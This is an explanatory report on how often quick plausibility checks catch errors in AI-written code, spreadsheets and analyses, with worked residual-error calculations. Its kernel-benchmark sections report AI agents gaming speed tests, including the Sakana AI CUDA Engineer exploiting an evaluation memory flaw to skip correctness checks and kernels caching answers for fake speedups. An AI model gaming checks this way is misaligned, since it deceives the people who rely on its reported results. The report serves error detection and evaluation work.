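# How well cheap plausibility checks catch errors in AI-generated technical work

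## What a plausibility check is and how its catch rate is measured

A plausibility check is a quick test of whether a result could be right, made without redoing the work. People who ask an AI system for a program, a spreadsheet or a statistical analysis usually make a few such checks before using it. They glance at the plot, compare a total with a rough guess, skim the code or try an input or two. Redoing the work would be safer, but it would take most of the time the AI saved. Whether these checks are good enough depends largely on what share of the errors they catch.

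*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. An AI agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It merged the two tables without specifying which rows belonged together, so the software paired every entry in the first list with every entry in the second. The program ran without reporting a problem and produced a table of 25 rows instead of five. Reading the first few values would not have revealed the mistake, because they were real entries from the two lists, but counting the rows would have revealed it at once.

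This is a silent error, meaning the program keeps running and its output looks normal. A user would notice a crash or an error message without a check.

### Three types of error

Errors also differ in how they arise. A mechanical error is a slip in executing a correct plan, such as a mistyped number or a spreadsheet total that omits the last row. A logic error is a wrong formula, algorithm or method, carried out as intended. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of a clinical analysis that selects patients by visit date when it should use diagnosis date, an error that can occur even if the query has no coding mistakes.

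An omission error leaves out something the task needed. In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent (an AI system that writes, runs and revises code over many steps) implement a published model of how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, escapes from an irradiated ceramic. The agent left out the term for radiation damage that heals as the material heats up. The resulting model looked plausible but overestimated the trapped tritium. The original publication was ambiguous on this point, so a reader comparing the code with it could also have missed the omission. Human review and extensive testing found the error.

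The types of error matter because a check can find an error only if it is visible where the checker looks. A patient reader can spot a wrong cell reference in the formula. A wrong method may look fine on every line and still give a total ten times too large. To notice an omission, the checker has to know beforehand what should be there. Omissions may also be common. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, confirmed 170 cases in which AI-written code passed its functional checks but contained a security flaw, and classed 48.2% of them as omissions. All of that code came from GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so the share may have changed since.

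### Seeding and auditing

The catch rate of a check is the share of the errors present that the check reveals. It is awkward to measure because someone has to know how many errors are present.

One way to measure a catch rate is to plant errors in a piece of work, give it to checkers and count how many they find. Many experiments on spreadsheet and code inspection follow this design. If some of the material is free of errors, the same experiment also gives the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct results that the check flags.

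*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) shows why both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate are necessary. The checkers were AI agents, and the experimenters tampered with the tools that the agents called. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of 936 trials when a tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% of 374 trials when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of 306 trials in which the call had succeeded, so part of the 58.8% is general suspicion.

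Seeding errors tends to overstate a check's catch rate, because the experimenter can plant only errors that somebody has thought of, and participants usually know, or soon guess, that there is something to find. It also leaves out a difficulty of real supervision, where a person who misunderstood the problem when writing the request will judge the answer with the same misunderstanding.

*Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an extreme case from a test of a system that extracts values from technical datasheets. The experimenters made 50 runs defective by withholding some of the AI's tools, then set the final value to one that passed the accuracy check. Scoring the value alone flagged none of the runs, while a detector aimed at the process flagged all 50. That 100% catch rate covers only two kinds of sabotage. The paper also reports that in the live service, a genuine failure to find a quoted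 value again in its source raises no flag.

Laboratory studies can also underestimate the catch rate, because participants see unfamiliar material for a short time with nothing at stake. Someone who has managed a department's budget for years knows roughly what the total should be and may catch an error that a volunteer would miss.

The other solution is to audit real work and count the errors found. These errors are genuine, but the total is unknown, so the count is only a minimum. Any catch rate computed from it is inflated, because the errors nobody found are missing from the denominator. Suppose a quick check finds six errors and a slower one finds four more. The quick check appears to catch 60% of the errors, but if five more remain undiscovered, its true catch rate is 40%.

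A partial remedy is to have two people search independently. If one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they found 16, so about four remain. The estimate assumes all errors are equally hard to find. In practice both people tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low.

*Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) is an unusually detailed audit of this kind. It covers the development history of a 21,000-line Python tool written entirely by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The saved versions of a program do not show mistakes that the AI fixed before saving, so Leith searched the session transcripts for a failed test run followed by an edit and then a passing run. In some of these sequences, the AI had broken the code on purpose to see whether a test would fail. Leith had Claude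 filter those out by reading the transcripts, and a human checked every episode that Claude labelled a defect.

Of 105 code-writing events, 15 (14.3%) contained a real error. Eight errors were in the tests, four were in the production code, and three occurred because the AI changed the code correctly but didn't update the tests to match. The audit counted only errors that the AI's own tests caught, so 14.3% is a lower bound on the error rate. The audit also can't measure those tests' catch rate, because it doesn't include the errors they missed. The study by Bai and colleagues has a similar limit, because a human reviewed only the code that a security scanner or a risk score had already flagged.

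Neither problem arises in the same form when there is an oracle, a trusted source of right answers. Several 2026 benchmarks let AI agents make their own mistakes and then count them with hidden tests. The count is only as reliable as the tests, and a casual supervisor doesn't have such tests.

### The residual error rate

A supervisor mostly wants to know something other than the catch rate: given that this piece of work passed my check, how likely is it still to be wrong? That is the residual error rate. It depends on p, the share of work that is wrong before anyone checks it, on the catch rate d and on the false alarm rate f:

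residual error rate = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The numerator is wrong work that slips through. The denominator is everything that passes, wrong or right.

With p = 0.20, d = 0.60 and f = 0.05, a check on 1,000 pieces of work catches 120 of the 200 wrong pieces and passes the other 80. It wrongly flags 40 of the 800 correct pieces and passes 760. The residual error rate among the 840 pieces that pass is 80/840, or about 9.5%, which is roughly half the original 20% even though the check catches most errors.

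With f held at 5%, the residual error rate moves as follows:

| Share of work wrong (p) | d = 30% | d = 60% | d = 80% | d = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.7% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 7.6% | 4.5% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 15.6% | 9.5% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| 40% | 32.9% | 21.9% | 12.3% | 6.6% |

The pattern is easier to see in odds, the ratio of wrong to right. The odds after the check equal p/(1 − p) multiplied by (1 − d)/(1 − f), so d affects them only through 1 − d, the share of errors the check misses. Raising d from 30% to 60% removes less than half of the misses, while raising it from 60% to 90% removes three quarters of them.

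Halving p lowers the share of passed work that is wrong by almost the same amount as halving the misses. In the worked example, reducing p from 20% to 10% lowers that share to 4.5%, and raising d from 60% to 80% lowers it to 5.0%. In practice p probably matters more because it varies so much from task to task, as the measurements below show. A supervisor who does not know p cannot tell how likely it is that work that passed the check is wrong.

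The false alarm rate has a smaller effect on the result, though false alarms take up time. With the agents' catch rate (d = 58.8%) and false alarm rate (f = 26.8%) from *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, and p at 20%, the residual error rate is 12.3%, compared with 9.5% in the worked example, where d is nearly the same. If d equals f, the check flags wrong and right work equally often, so passing it is no evidence that the work is right.

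Some real checks come close to that limit. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten coding agents build software features in successive stages and graded each stage with hidden tests. The tests of the newly requested behaviour were passed in 50.4% of all stages, and in 52.7% of stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing. Knowing that the agent's tests had passed therefore lowered the chance of an error from 49.6% to 47.3%. If every stage that did not end on a passing test counts as flagged, these figures give a d of about 30% and an f of about 23%.

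The formula covers one check. Adding a second helps only if it catches errors the first misses. Two checks that each catch 60% of errors would together miss 16% if their misses were independent, but 40% if both caught the same errors. Real pairs fall somewhere between, so it is useful to know which types of error each check can find at all.

### How much AI work is wrong

The error rate, p, is now low for small, well-specified coding requests. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten agents on 5,600 requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. The agents got about 5% wrong when they worked on one request at a time, starting from code written by the projects' developers.

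When each agent instead built on its own unchecked code in chains of 20 requests, the share of requests it got wrong rose to 16% to 34%, depending on the model. The share rose because unnoticed mistakes stayed in the project, and a request that builds on broken code fails about twice as often. The agents did not write noticeably worse code in the chains. A check with d = 60% and f = 5% would leave roughly 2% of the single requests wrong, but 7% to 18% of the chained ones.

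Agents fail larger tasks more often. In the test by Wang and colleagues, they failed 37.3% of first stages, where they had no earlier mistakes that could interfere. The stages covered four programming languages, and their reference solutions had a median of 426 changed lines. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 16.4% of these first stages, against 3.5% of the single requests in the study by Cuadron and Gupta. The two studies differ in more than their tasks, but a gap that wide for one model suggests that a value of p measured on one kind of work should not be used for another.

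Data analysis looks even harder. Yan and colleagues ran two agent systems, an existing one and their own, on 1,054 analysis tasks. Of the results each system delivered, 41.8% from the existing one and 28.1% from their own were silently wrong. The tasks were demanding, and both systems ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is not among the strongest models.

Leith provides a rare measurement of errors in answers written in words rather than code. Two AI models fact-checked about 3,900 statements from Claude's replies during the same project, and a human who rechecked 400 of the verdicts agreed with nearly all of them. About 6% of simple factual statements were wrong. A reply can contain many statements, so the share of replies with at least one inaccuracy was higher, at 21.6% to 23.0% depending on which model did the scoring. These figures come from a single project and exclude proposals for design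 changes, which are harder to score.

### Errors that stop the program

Some of this wrong work can be caught without a plausibility check, because the code crashes or fails to compile, meaning that the machine cannot translate it into a program. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, classified 86,726 such failures in solutions that seven older models wrote for programming-contest problems. Of these, 52,669 were failures to compile and 34,057 were crashes or other errors during a run. Many were elementary. In C++, 56.6% of the compilation errors came from a missing import, the line that makes ready-made code available to the program.

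Whether an error stops the program or passes silently depends partly on the programming language. Numeric overflow, where a calculation exceeds the largest number that a variable can hold, made up 44% of the runtime errors in Rust and about 4% to 5% in C, C++ and Java. Rust stops the program on overflow in debug mode, while the other three languages continue with a corrupted number, so the models were not necessarily worse at arithmetic in Rust. Similarly, careless reading of input tends to crash a Java or Rust program but give a C or C++ program wrong data.

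Loud errors need no plausibility check, so p in the formula should be the share of wrong results among work that ran to the end. *PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026), which describes the benchmark behind those samples, gives the figures needed to calculate it. In Rust, the small model Qwen2.5:14b solved 24% of the problems. Another 17% of its attempts ran but gave wrong output, and the rest failed to compile, crashed or timed out. If the user discards attempts that did not finish, p is 17 / (24 + 17), or 41%, rather than 76%. GPT-4.1-mini solved 67% and gave wrong output in 21%, so p falls only from 33% to 24%.

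The stronger model fails less often, but its failures are more likely to be silent. Wrong outputs made up 64% of its failures, compared with 22% of the weaker model's. *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026) found a similar tendency among open models, where compilation errors made up a smaller share of failures as models improved.

Coding agents run their own code before handing it over, which should remove many loud errors, but some survive. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) attributes 26.2% of 263 final failures to code that did not build or broke down when it ran. Wang and colleagues found that 18.1% of failed stages failed because the hidden tests would not compile against the agent's code, usually because a name was missing or mismatched. In data analysis, Yan and colleagues classed 405 of 580 failed runs (69.8%) as producing normal-looking results with no report of failure.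 These counts use different definitions, but in all three studies around 70% to 80% of the agents' failures were silent. If 18.1% of the failed first stages in *FeatureArc* were loud, discarding them would lower p from 37% to about 33%.

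## Comparing a result with a rough estimate, its units and its physical limits

When a program finishes and prints a number, the easiest check for a supervisor is whether the number is about the right size. The supervisor first works out a rough answer by a different method, ideally before looking at the AI's result, and then decides how far apart the two numbers may be before the difference counts as a warning. If the gap exceeds that tolerance, the supervisor looks for the cause.

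Suppose an AI-written spreadsheet gives a city's yearly spending on school lunches as $690,000. A supervisor knows that the city has about 20,000 pupils, and guesses that half of them eat a school lunch, that each lunch costs $4 and that the school year has 180 days. The estimate is then 10,000 × $4 × 180, or $7.2 million. The spreadsheet's total is about a tenth of this, perhaps because it includes only one month of the school year instead of ten.

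For a single multiplication, the tolerance can be exact. Craghead (1991), in *An Investigation into the Effect of Motivation on Learning Computational Estimation*, describes rounding both numbers down and then both up. The product of 465 and 87 must lie between 400 × 80 = 32,000 and 500 × 90 = 45,000, so any answer outside that range is wrong. When the estimate rests on guesses, as with the lunches, someone has to judge how wide the tolerance should be, and that choice largely determines which errors the check can find.

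### How large an error has to be

Rough estimates tend to be off by a factor rather than a fixed amount, so we can measure their errors more conveniently on a log10 scale, where 1 is a factor of ten and 0.3 is a factor of two. Suppose the estimator's error is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3, so about two thirds of the estimates are within a factor of two of the truth. Suppose also that the supervisor flags any result more than 0.5 from the estimate, a factor of about 3.2. The standard deviation and the threshold are assumptions about a decent guess on a familiar subject, not measurements.

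If the AI's result is too large by a factor k, the catch rate is

d(k) = Φ((log10 k − 0.5) / 0.3) + Φ((−log10 k − 0.5) / 0.3)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The first term covers results that look too high, and the second covers the rare case where the estimate was so high that the inflated result looks too low. Results that are too small by the same factor have the same catch rate.

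- Correct result (k = 1): Φ(−1.67) + Φ(−1.67) = 9.6%, which is the false alarm rate.
- Tenfold error: Φ(1.67) + Φ(−5) = 95.2%.
- Twofold error: Φ(−0.66) + Φ(−2.67) = 25.7%.
- Result 20% too high: Φ(−1.40) + Φ(−1.93) = 10.7%.

The check therefore flags a 20% error about as often as it flags a correct result. If 20% of results are wrong before the check, the residual error rate is 1.3% when all the errors are tenfold, 17.0% when they are all twofold, and 19.8% when they are all 20% errors.

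A more accurate estimate makes the check much better at catching errors. In the next table, the tolerance scales with the estimator's error, which keeps the false alarm rate constant at 9.6%.

| Error in the result | Estimate typically within a factor of 1.26 (SD 0.1) | Within a factor of 2 (SD 0.3) | Within a factor of 4 (SD 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% too high | 20% | 11% | 10% |
| Twofold | 91% | 26% | 14% |
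| Fivefold | over 99% | 75% | 31% |
| Tenfold | over 99% | 95% | 50% |
| Hundredfold | over 99% | over 99% | 95% |

Someone who has last year's total may be in the first column. Which column a person is in also depends on the arithmetic. Hanson and Hogan (2000), in *Computational Estimation Skill of College Students*, asked 77 students for quick estimates. The students did well on most additions and subtractions of whole numbers but poorly on multiplying and dividing decimals and on subtracting fractions. Decimals and fractions are common in rates, percentages and unit prices, so a supervisor may well estimate worst where a misplaced decimal point is most likely.

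The model also applies only if the estimate is independent of the result, which is hard to ensure once the checker has seen the result. Craghead cites research from 1980 in which students who saw several possible answers often made no estimate of their own and just considered whether to accept each one. If seeing the AI's number pulls the estimate halfway towards it on the log scale, the catch rate for a tenfold error drops from 95% to 50%.

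### Experiments with a calculator that gives wrong answers

To test whether people notice wrong numbers, psychologists and mathematics educators have given them calculators rigged to produce errors. Craghead summarises the earliest of these experiments, in which Reys, Bestgen, Rybolt and Wyatt (1980) chose students and adults who were good at estimating and had them check their estimates on such a calculator. Even these people usually accepted the calculator's answer and assumed that their own estimate was wrong, although they had estimated properly.

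Glasgow and Reys used a rigged calculator again in 1998 to see how far numerate college students defer to the machine. *When calculators lie* (LaCour, Cantú and Davis, 2019) gives the most detailed results, from three studies with undergraduates. Students solved six problems with an on-screen calculator, believing they were helping to test a tutoring program. For half of the 240 students in the first study, the calculator added 15% to the answers to the third and fifth problems. The researchers counted a student as suspicious on a problem if the student retyped the calculation or entered the correct answer instead of the displayed one.

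The second study, with 120 students, raised the added error to 120%. It also included two answers that broke a basic rule. One had the wrong sign, and the other gave the product of two numbers below 1 as larger than either number. The shares below cover only students who used the calculator on the problem.

| Study | Problem | Correct answer | Displayed answer | Students who showed suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
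| 1 | 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 60 | 20 of 94 (21%) |
| 1 | 6,766 / 12 | 563.83 | 648 | 8 of 109 (7%) |
| 2 | 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 114 | 53 of 87 (61%) |
| 2 | 6,766 / 12 | 563.83 | about 1,240 | 16 of 110 (15%) |
| 2 | −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | 42 of 72 (58%) |
| 2 | 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26 of 99 (26%) |

The log-scale model gives a catch rate of 10% for a 15% error and 30% for a 120% error. The students did somewhat worse than the model on the division and better on the subtraction, which many people can do in their heads. They also raised false alarms at far below the model's assumed rate. When the calculator worked properly, fewer than 2% retyped the subtraction and none retyped the division. Most of these students were probably not comparing the answer with anything, which fits earlier research, reported by LaCour and colleagues, that students almost never make a rough estimate before they calculate.

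Framing made a large difference when the error was big. In the second study, half of the students saw bare arithmetic, and the other half saw the same problems as everyday questions, such as how old a grandmother born in 1942 was in 1994. The everyday version multiplied the odds of suspicion by about eight. A comparison across the studies in *When calculators lie* suggests that the larger error had little effect on students who saw bare arithmetic. The calculator's answer of 114 is implausible as the grandmother's age but unremarkable as a number on its own. In the first study, where the calculator gave her age as 60, framing made no detectable difference. Neither did a four-second delay before the answer appeared, which the researchers had hoped would give students time to estimate.

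Numeracy mattered in all three studies. In the second, each extra point on a 28-question test raised the odds of suspicion by about 13%.

Payment did not clearly help. The third study repeated the second with 122 new students and offered good performers a chance of a $5 gift card. Their numeracy scores were higher than those of the earlier groups, so they were probably trying harder, but 53 of 96 showed suspicion on the subtraction and 28 of 94 on the division. (The paper prints these as 52% and 38%, but the counts give 55% and 30%. Arithmetic consistency tests on published statistics look for this kind of error.) The rate on the division was twice that of the second study, but the overall difference between the two studies was not statistically significant. The comparison is also weaker than a randomised one because the studies used separate groups of students.

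These experiments measured whether people notice an error without being asked to look for one. A supervisor who deliberately makes an estimate should do better, and people may trust an AI system less than a calculator. Even so, nearly 40% of the students did not notice the error when they saw a grandmother's age given as 114, or the number 114 without context where the answer should have been 52.

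### Units

A related check looks at a result's units rather than its size. Quantities can be added, subtracted or compared only if they have the same unit, and multiplying or dividing quantities does the same to their units. For example, the height of a thrown ball is x = ½at² + v₀t + x₀. Acceleration (m/s²) times time squared gives metres, speed times time gives metres, and the starting height is already in metres, so the three terms can be added. If the code had t instead of t², the first term would be in metres per second, and the check would catch the mistake however little it changed the answer.

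The check therefore complements the rough estimate, which catches unit errors only when the conversion factor is large. Entering centimetres as metres is a hundredfold error, which the estimator with a standard deviation of 0.3 will almost always catch. Confusing pounds of force with newtons is an error of a factor of 4.45, which the same estimator catches about 69% of the time. Confusing miles with kilometres is a factor of 1.6, which it catches about 17% of the time.

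Scientists have long checked units on paper, and software can do it for code. *Incremental units-of-measure verification* (Danish, Orchard and Rice, 2024) describes such a tool for Fortran, a language common in scientific computing. The programmer writes units in comments beside a few variables. The tool turns every addition, comparison and assignment into an equation between units, solves the equations together, and either works out the units of the remaining variables or reports a conflict. In the thrown-ball example, labelling three variables with their units is enough to determine the units of the other two. Danish and colleagues cite NASA's $327 million Mars Climate Orbiter, which was lost after ground software sent numbers in imperial units where the spacecraft needed metric ones. A physicist also spotted a wrong unit factor in a cosmology program that an AI had written.

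Checking that units are consistent misses many errors. Danish and colleagues cite a proof that a function of one variable that accepts any unit, and returns its result in the same unit, can only multiply its input by a fixed number. Checking units can't determine that number. It also can't catch a missing ½ in the formula for the ball, a flipped minus sign, or one length used in place of another.

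Many tools also compare only dimensions, such as length or time, and treat centimetres and metres as the same thing. *SA4U* (Taylor, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from ArduPilot, a widely used open-source control program for drones. One function subtracted a distance in metres from a distance in centimetres, so the drone could fail to recognise that it would pass too close to an obstacle. The mix-up is easy to make because the message format ArduPilot uses gives distances in metres in over 450 fields and in centimetres in 35 others.

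SA4U stores each unit's scale along with its dimension, so it can distinguish units that differ only in scale, such as metres and centimetres. It works out many of the units by running the drone's software in a simulator and matching the variables against physical quantities whose units are known. It found 14 previously unknown errors in ArduPilot and a similar program, PX4. The number it missed is unknown, so we can't calculate a catch rate. Taylor and colleagues cite research in which unit errors made up over 10% of the bugs in drone software, and over 30% of those errors caused crashes.

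Few programmers use these tools, probably in part because they have to label variables with units. *Guiding user annotations for units-of-measure verification* (2020) reports about one variable for every ten lines of scientific Fortran, so a 10,000-line program would need around 1,000 labels. Working out units automatically removed about 80% of the labelling in a set of small programs. An AI system could write the remaining labels, but if its formula is wrong, it might give a variable the unit that formula implies.

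### Totals and hard limits

Some totals must match exactly, apart from rounding. The parts of a budget must sum to the whole, and a processing step that adds no new cases to a table should leave its row count unchanged. Comparing such totals can reveal an error of a fraction of a percent, which a rough estimate would miss.

Checking a total cannot catch errors that cancel out or that move something from one part to another. If the AI books a $10,000 invoice to the wrong department, the grand total is still right. Similarly, a physical simulation can have the right total number of atoms but put too many of them in the wrong place.

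Hard limits are values that a correct result cannot pass, so a result beyond a properly derived limit is certainly wrong. For example, a share of a whole cannot exceed 100%, a probability cannot exceed 1 and a count cannot be negative. Whether a limit catches an error depends on how close the correct answer is to the limit. Doubling a true share of 60% gives an impossible 120%, but doubling 40% gives 80%, which is within the limit. If true shares are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the 100% limit catches a fraction 1 − 1/k of the results that are k times too large. That is 90% of tenfold errors, 50% of twofold errors and 17% of results that are 20% too high. The 100% limit never catches a share that is too small.

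Computer hardware sets limits too. Companies now have AI agents write kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on graphics chips, and judge the kernels by their speed. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* works out the shortest possible time for multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on Nvidia's H100 chip. The multiplication takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, arithmetic operations, and the chip can do at most about 990 trillion a second at the precision used, so the arithmetic needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data in and out of memory needs at least 0.029 milliseconds. Since the two can overlap, the limit is 0.138 milliseconds, and a kernel that appears to finish sooner has not done the full calculation.

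*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), Nvidia's test of AI-written kernels, applies this check by auditing any kernel that runs faster than the physical limit allows. The time limit and other safeguards, including an AI model that read the code, together flagged 14.5% of the agents' submissions for reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the test.

Large fake speedups can stay within the limit. Lin and colleagues found kernels that were ten times faster than the standard software but still more than ten times slower than the hardware allows, so a further fake speedup of several times would not have exceeded the limit. The check can also raise false alarms. The limit is calculated from the size of the data and not its content, so a legitimate kernel that exploits repeated values could run faster than the calculated limit.

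### The AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known case of implausible kernel speeds involves Sakana AI, a Japanese company. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, February 2025) presented a system that rewrote operations from PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, as faster kernels. The median speedup over PyTorch was 1.34 times, but the headline results were 381 times for one operation and 147 times for multiplying lower triangular matrices, in which every entry above the diagonal is zero.

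A rough estimate would have raised doubts about the second figure. Skipping the zeros reduces the arithmetic to about a sixth. The remaining factor of about 25 would mean that PyTorch had been running at 4% of the new kernel's speed per arithmetic operation, which is hard to believe of a routine specialists have tuned for years. The comparison runs in the technical report, *The AI CUDA Engineer*, also cast doubt on the figure, since their best speedup for this operation is about 4.5 times.

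Outsiders tested the kernels and could not confirm the speedups. Sakana then issued a statement, which Halfacree (2025) quotes in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The company said the system had found ways to exploit the benchmark's tasks, as well as a memory exploit in the evaluation code that "in a number of cases, allowed it to avoid checking for correctness." Sakana apologised to its readers and promised a revision. In the technical report, it now credits a Twitter user, @main_horse, with helping to identify the problem. It also says there that the team had sanity-checked its top kernels for accuracy over a range of inputs, so the developers' informal check was apparently not enough.

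In a September 2025 follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues ran a new version of the system on 200 tasks from the same benchmark and got an average speedup of 3.13 times. When they removed the tasks with exploitable flaws, the average fell to 1.49. Some of the fake speedups were between 50 and 120 times, large enough for anyone with a rough expectation to question. But the original average was 2.1 times too high, and under the log-scale model, an error of that size has only a 28% chance of being noticed.

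Agents still produce such results. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes early runs with reported speedups of more than 1,000 times. The kernels could store an answer and return it whenever the test repeated the same input, and they still passed the correctness checks. A 40% gain from cheating would have been much harder to notice.

### When nobody knows what to expect

All of these speed claims could be compared with PyTorch's own time and the chip's data sheet. A new result may have no such reference. Suppose the supervisor's guess is typically off by a factor of ten, a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale. Keeping false alarms at 9.6% then requires a tolerance of a factor of about 46, and the catch rate for a tenfold error falls to 26%, the same as for a twofold error on a familiar problem. With the old tolerance of 0.5 on that scale, the check would flag 76% of tenfold errors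 but also 62% of correct results.

A mistaken expectation can do harm. If a company's sales fell by 60% but an error in the analysis shows a fall of 5%, a manager who expected little change will accept the wrong figure and would have questioned the right one. This is not unusual, because people often ask for an analysis when they don't know the answer. Checking units, totals and hard limits still helps, because these checks don't depend on a guess about the size of the result, but a wrong method can pass all three.

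## Looking at a plot

A total reduces thousands of values to one number, so errors in individual values can go unnoticed. A plot keeps more of the detail, and a supervisor can see at a glance whether the values have the expected shape and whether any sit far from the rest.

An error is visible in a plot only if it changes the picture more than chance variation in correct data does. Suppose AI-written code charts a shop's orders over 20 days, averaging 100 a day. Counts like these typically have a standard deviation of about the square root of the average, or 10 orders. If the code lost 50 of one day's orders, almost anyone would notice, because that bar would be five standard deviations short, but losing only 10 would leave a bar that looks like many of the others.

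The viewer can't treat every odd bar as an error either. Among 20 correct bars, there is a 61% chance that at least one lies more than two standard deviations from the average. Flagging only bars more than three standard deviations away cuts the chance of a false alarm to about 5%, but then the code has to lose about 30 of an average day's orders before the viewer has an even chance of catching the error.

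Grouping can also hide an error. If the chart shows monthly totals, each bar stands for about 3,000 orders and varies by about 55, so the loss of 50 orders on one day doesn't stand out.

An error that affects every value equally may not change a plot's shape. If the code halves every count, the plotting software rescales the axis and the bars look the same. To catch this, the viewer has to read the numbers on the axis and compare them with a rough estimate.

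### How often people see a flaw

Correll, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Looks Good to Me*, measured how well people find flawed data by eye. They recruited 32 people online and excluded from the analysis two who got none of the training questions right. In each trial, participants saw 20 small charts and had to pick out the flawed one. The other 19 each showed 50 random points from the same bell-shaped distribution. The flawed chart had an error added deliberately, involving 10, 15 or 20 points, which was a spike (many identical values), a clump of outliers at one end, or a gap where values were missing from the middle.

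There were three kinds of chart. A histogram uses bars to count the values in each range, or bin. A dot plot has one semi-transparent dot per value, and a density plot smooths the data into a curve. The researchers drew each kind with three settings, which made 81 trials per person.

Participants chose correctly in 48.6% of trials, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. The best participant scored 85% and the worst 11%. Participants took 10.9 seconds per trial on average, the kind of quick look a casual supervisor might give.

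| Flaw | Density plot | Dot plot | Histogram | All charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | 63% | 56% | 57% | 58.8% |
| Outliers | 64.3% | 41.7% | 39.8% | 48.6% |
| Gap | 43.5% | 46.8% | 25.5% | 38.6% |

(The spike rates for the separate chart types are calculated from the paper's averages.) Gaps were the hardest to see, which suggests that looking at a plot is less likely to catch omission errors. Larger spikes and gaps were easier to find than small ones, but the number of outliers made no significant difference.

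The chart's settings mattered as much as its type. Participants found the gap 7% of the time when the histogram had 7 bins, barely better than guessing, and 36% of the time when it had 14. A common rule of thumb, which the statistics language R uses by default, gives 7 bins for 50 points.

The widths of the bars probably explain the difference. If 7 bars divide a range from 0 to 1, each is 0.143 wide. Removing 15 neighbouring values from a dense part of the data leaves a gap about 0.09 to 0.11 wide. This gap can shorten a bar but not empty it, and chance also shortens bars. With 14 bars, each is 0.071 wide, and the gap sometimes empties one.

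No setting was best for every flaw. In density plots, less smoothing made spikes easier to see, while more smoothing made outliers stand out. In one example, 10 of the 50 points had the same value. Participants found this flaw 35% of the time in a heavily smoothed density plot and 85% of the time in a dot plot with faint dots. All the dots were fainter than the usual software defaults, because the defaults had turned most dot plots in pilot tests into nearly solid black lines.

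These accuracies are not catch rates, because participants had to choose one chart out of 20 and could not answer that nothing was wrong. A standard model of such choices gives a rough conversion. It assumes that each chart gives the viewer an impression of oddness, that these impressions are normally distributed, and that flawed charts seem odder on average. Under this model, viewers would pick the flawed chart 48.6% of the time if it seemed 1.8 standard deviations odder on average. A viewer with the same sensitivity who saw one chart at a time and wrongly flagged 5% of the correct ones would catch about 56% of the flawed ones. For gaps in a histogram, the catch rate would be about 7% with 7 bins and 42% with 14. If 20% of charts are flawed, checking the 7-bin version would lower the error rate only to 19.7% among the charts that pass.

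Correll and colleagues give several reasons to apply their results cautiously. Participants knew that a flaw existed and which kind to look for, whereas an analyst has to watch for every kind at once. Participants also saw 19 correct charts, which made the flaw harder to find but showed them how much correct data can vary. But they had no knowledge of the subject and no stake in the answer, which may have lowered their accuracy.

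Many people don't know how to judge sampling variation by eye. *A randomized trial in a massive online open course* found that participants did not know what a statistically significant relationship looks like in a plot but could learn to recognize one.

### Visualization mirages

Even a viewer who reads a chart perfectly can be misled by it. *Surfacing Visualization Mirages* (McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll, 2020) calls a chart a "visualization mirage" if, on a quick reading, it seems to support a message that a closer look at the chart, the data or the analysis would undermine. A garbled chart is not a mirage, because the viewer can see that something is wrong.

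Their main example uses data on countries' energy use from 2000 to 2012. A line chart of the yearly totals falls sharply in 2012 because many countries have no figure for that year, but it looks as if the world had begun to save energy. An analyst who notices the missing figures might switch from the total to the average, but then the line rises sharply, because the countries that remain are mostly rich ones that use a lot of energy. Both charts look reasonable, and neither shows that the data are incomplete. A chart of the number of countries in each year would show it immediately.

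In another example, someone has entered many of product A's sales under a lowercase "a", and the software counts only those under the capital letter. Product B appears to sell much more than A, but merging the two spellings reverses the result. AI-written code can easily produce this kind of silent error.

Averages can also hide the reason for a difference. McNutt and colleagues show that four different datasets can produce exactly the same bar chart, in which Y outsells X, so a reader can't tell the datasets apart by looking at the chart. In one dataset the difference comes from a single extreme value, in another from a value that may have been repeated by mistake, and in a third from having too few data points.

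AI systems that look for the causes of misleading charts have found some kinds of data error much more easily than others. Kashireddy, Fariha and Jasim (2026), in *Exploring Agentic Approaches for Data Issue Detection and Repair in AI-Assisted Visualization*, planted five errors in a table of 100 emergency calls. They gave four AI models the table and a chart of it, and asked them to find and repair the problem. All four noticed a missing value. Only GPT-5 found and corrected, without hints, a case where two columns had different times for the same call. It was also the only one to notice that two different places had the same coordinates.

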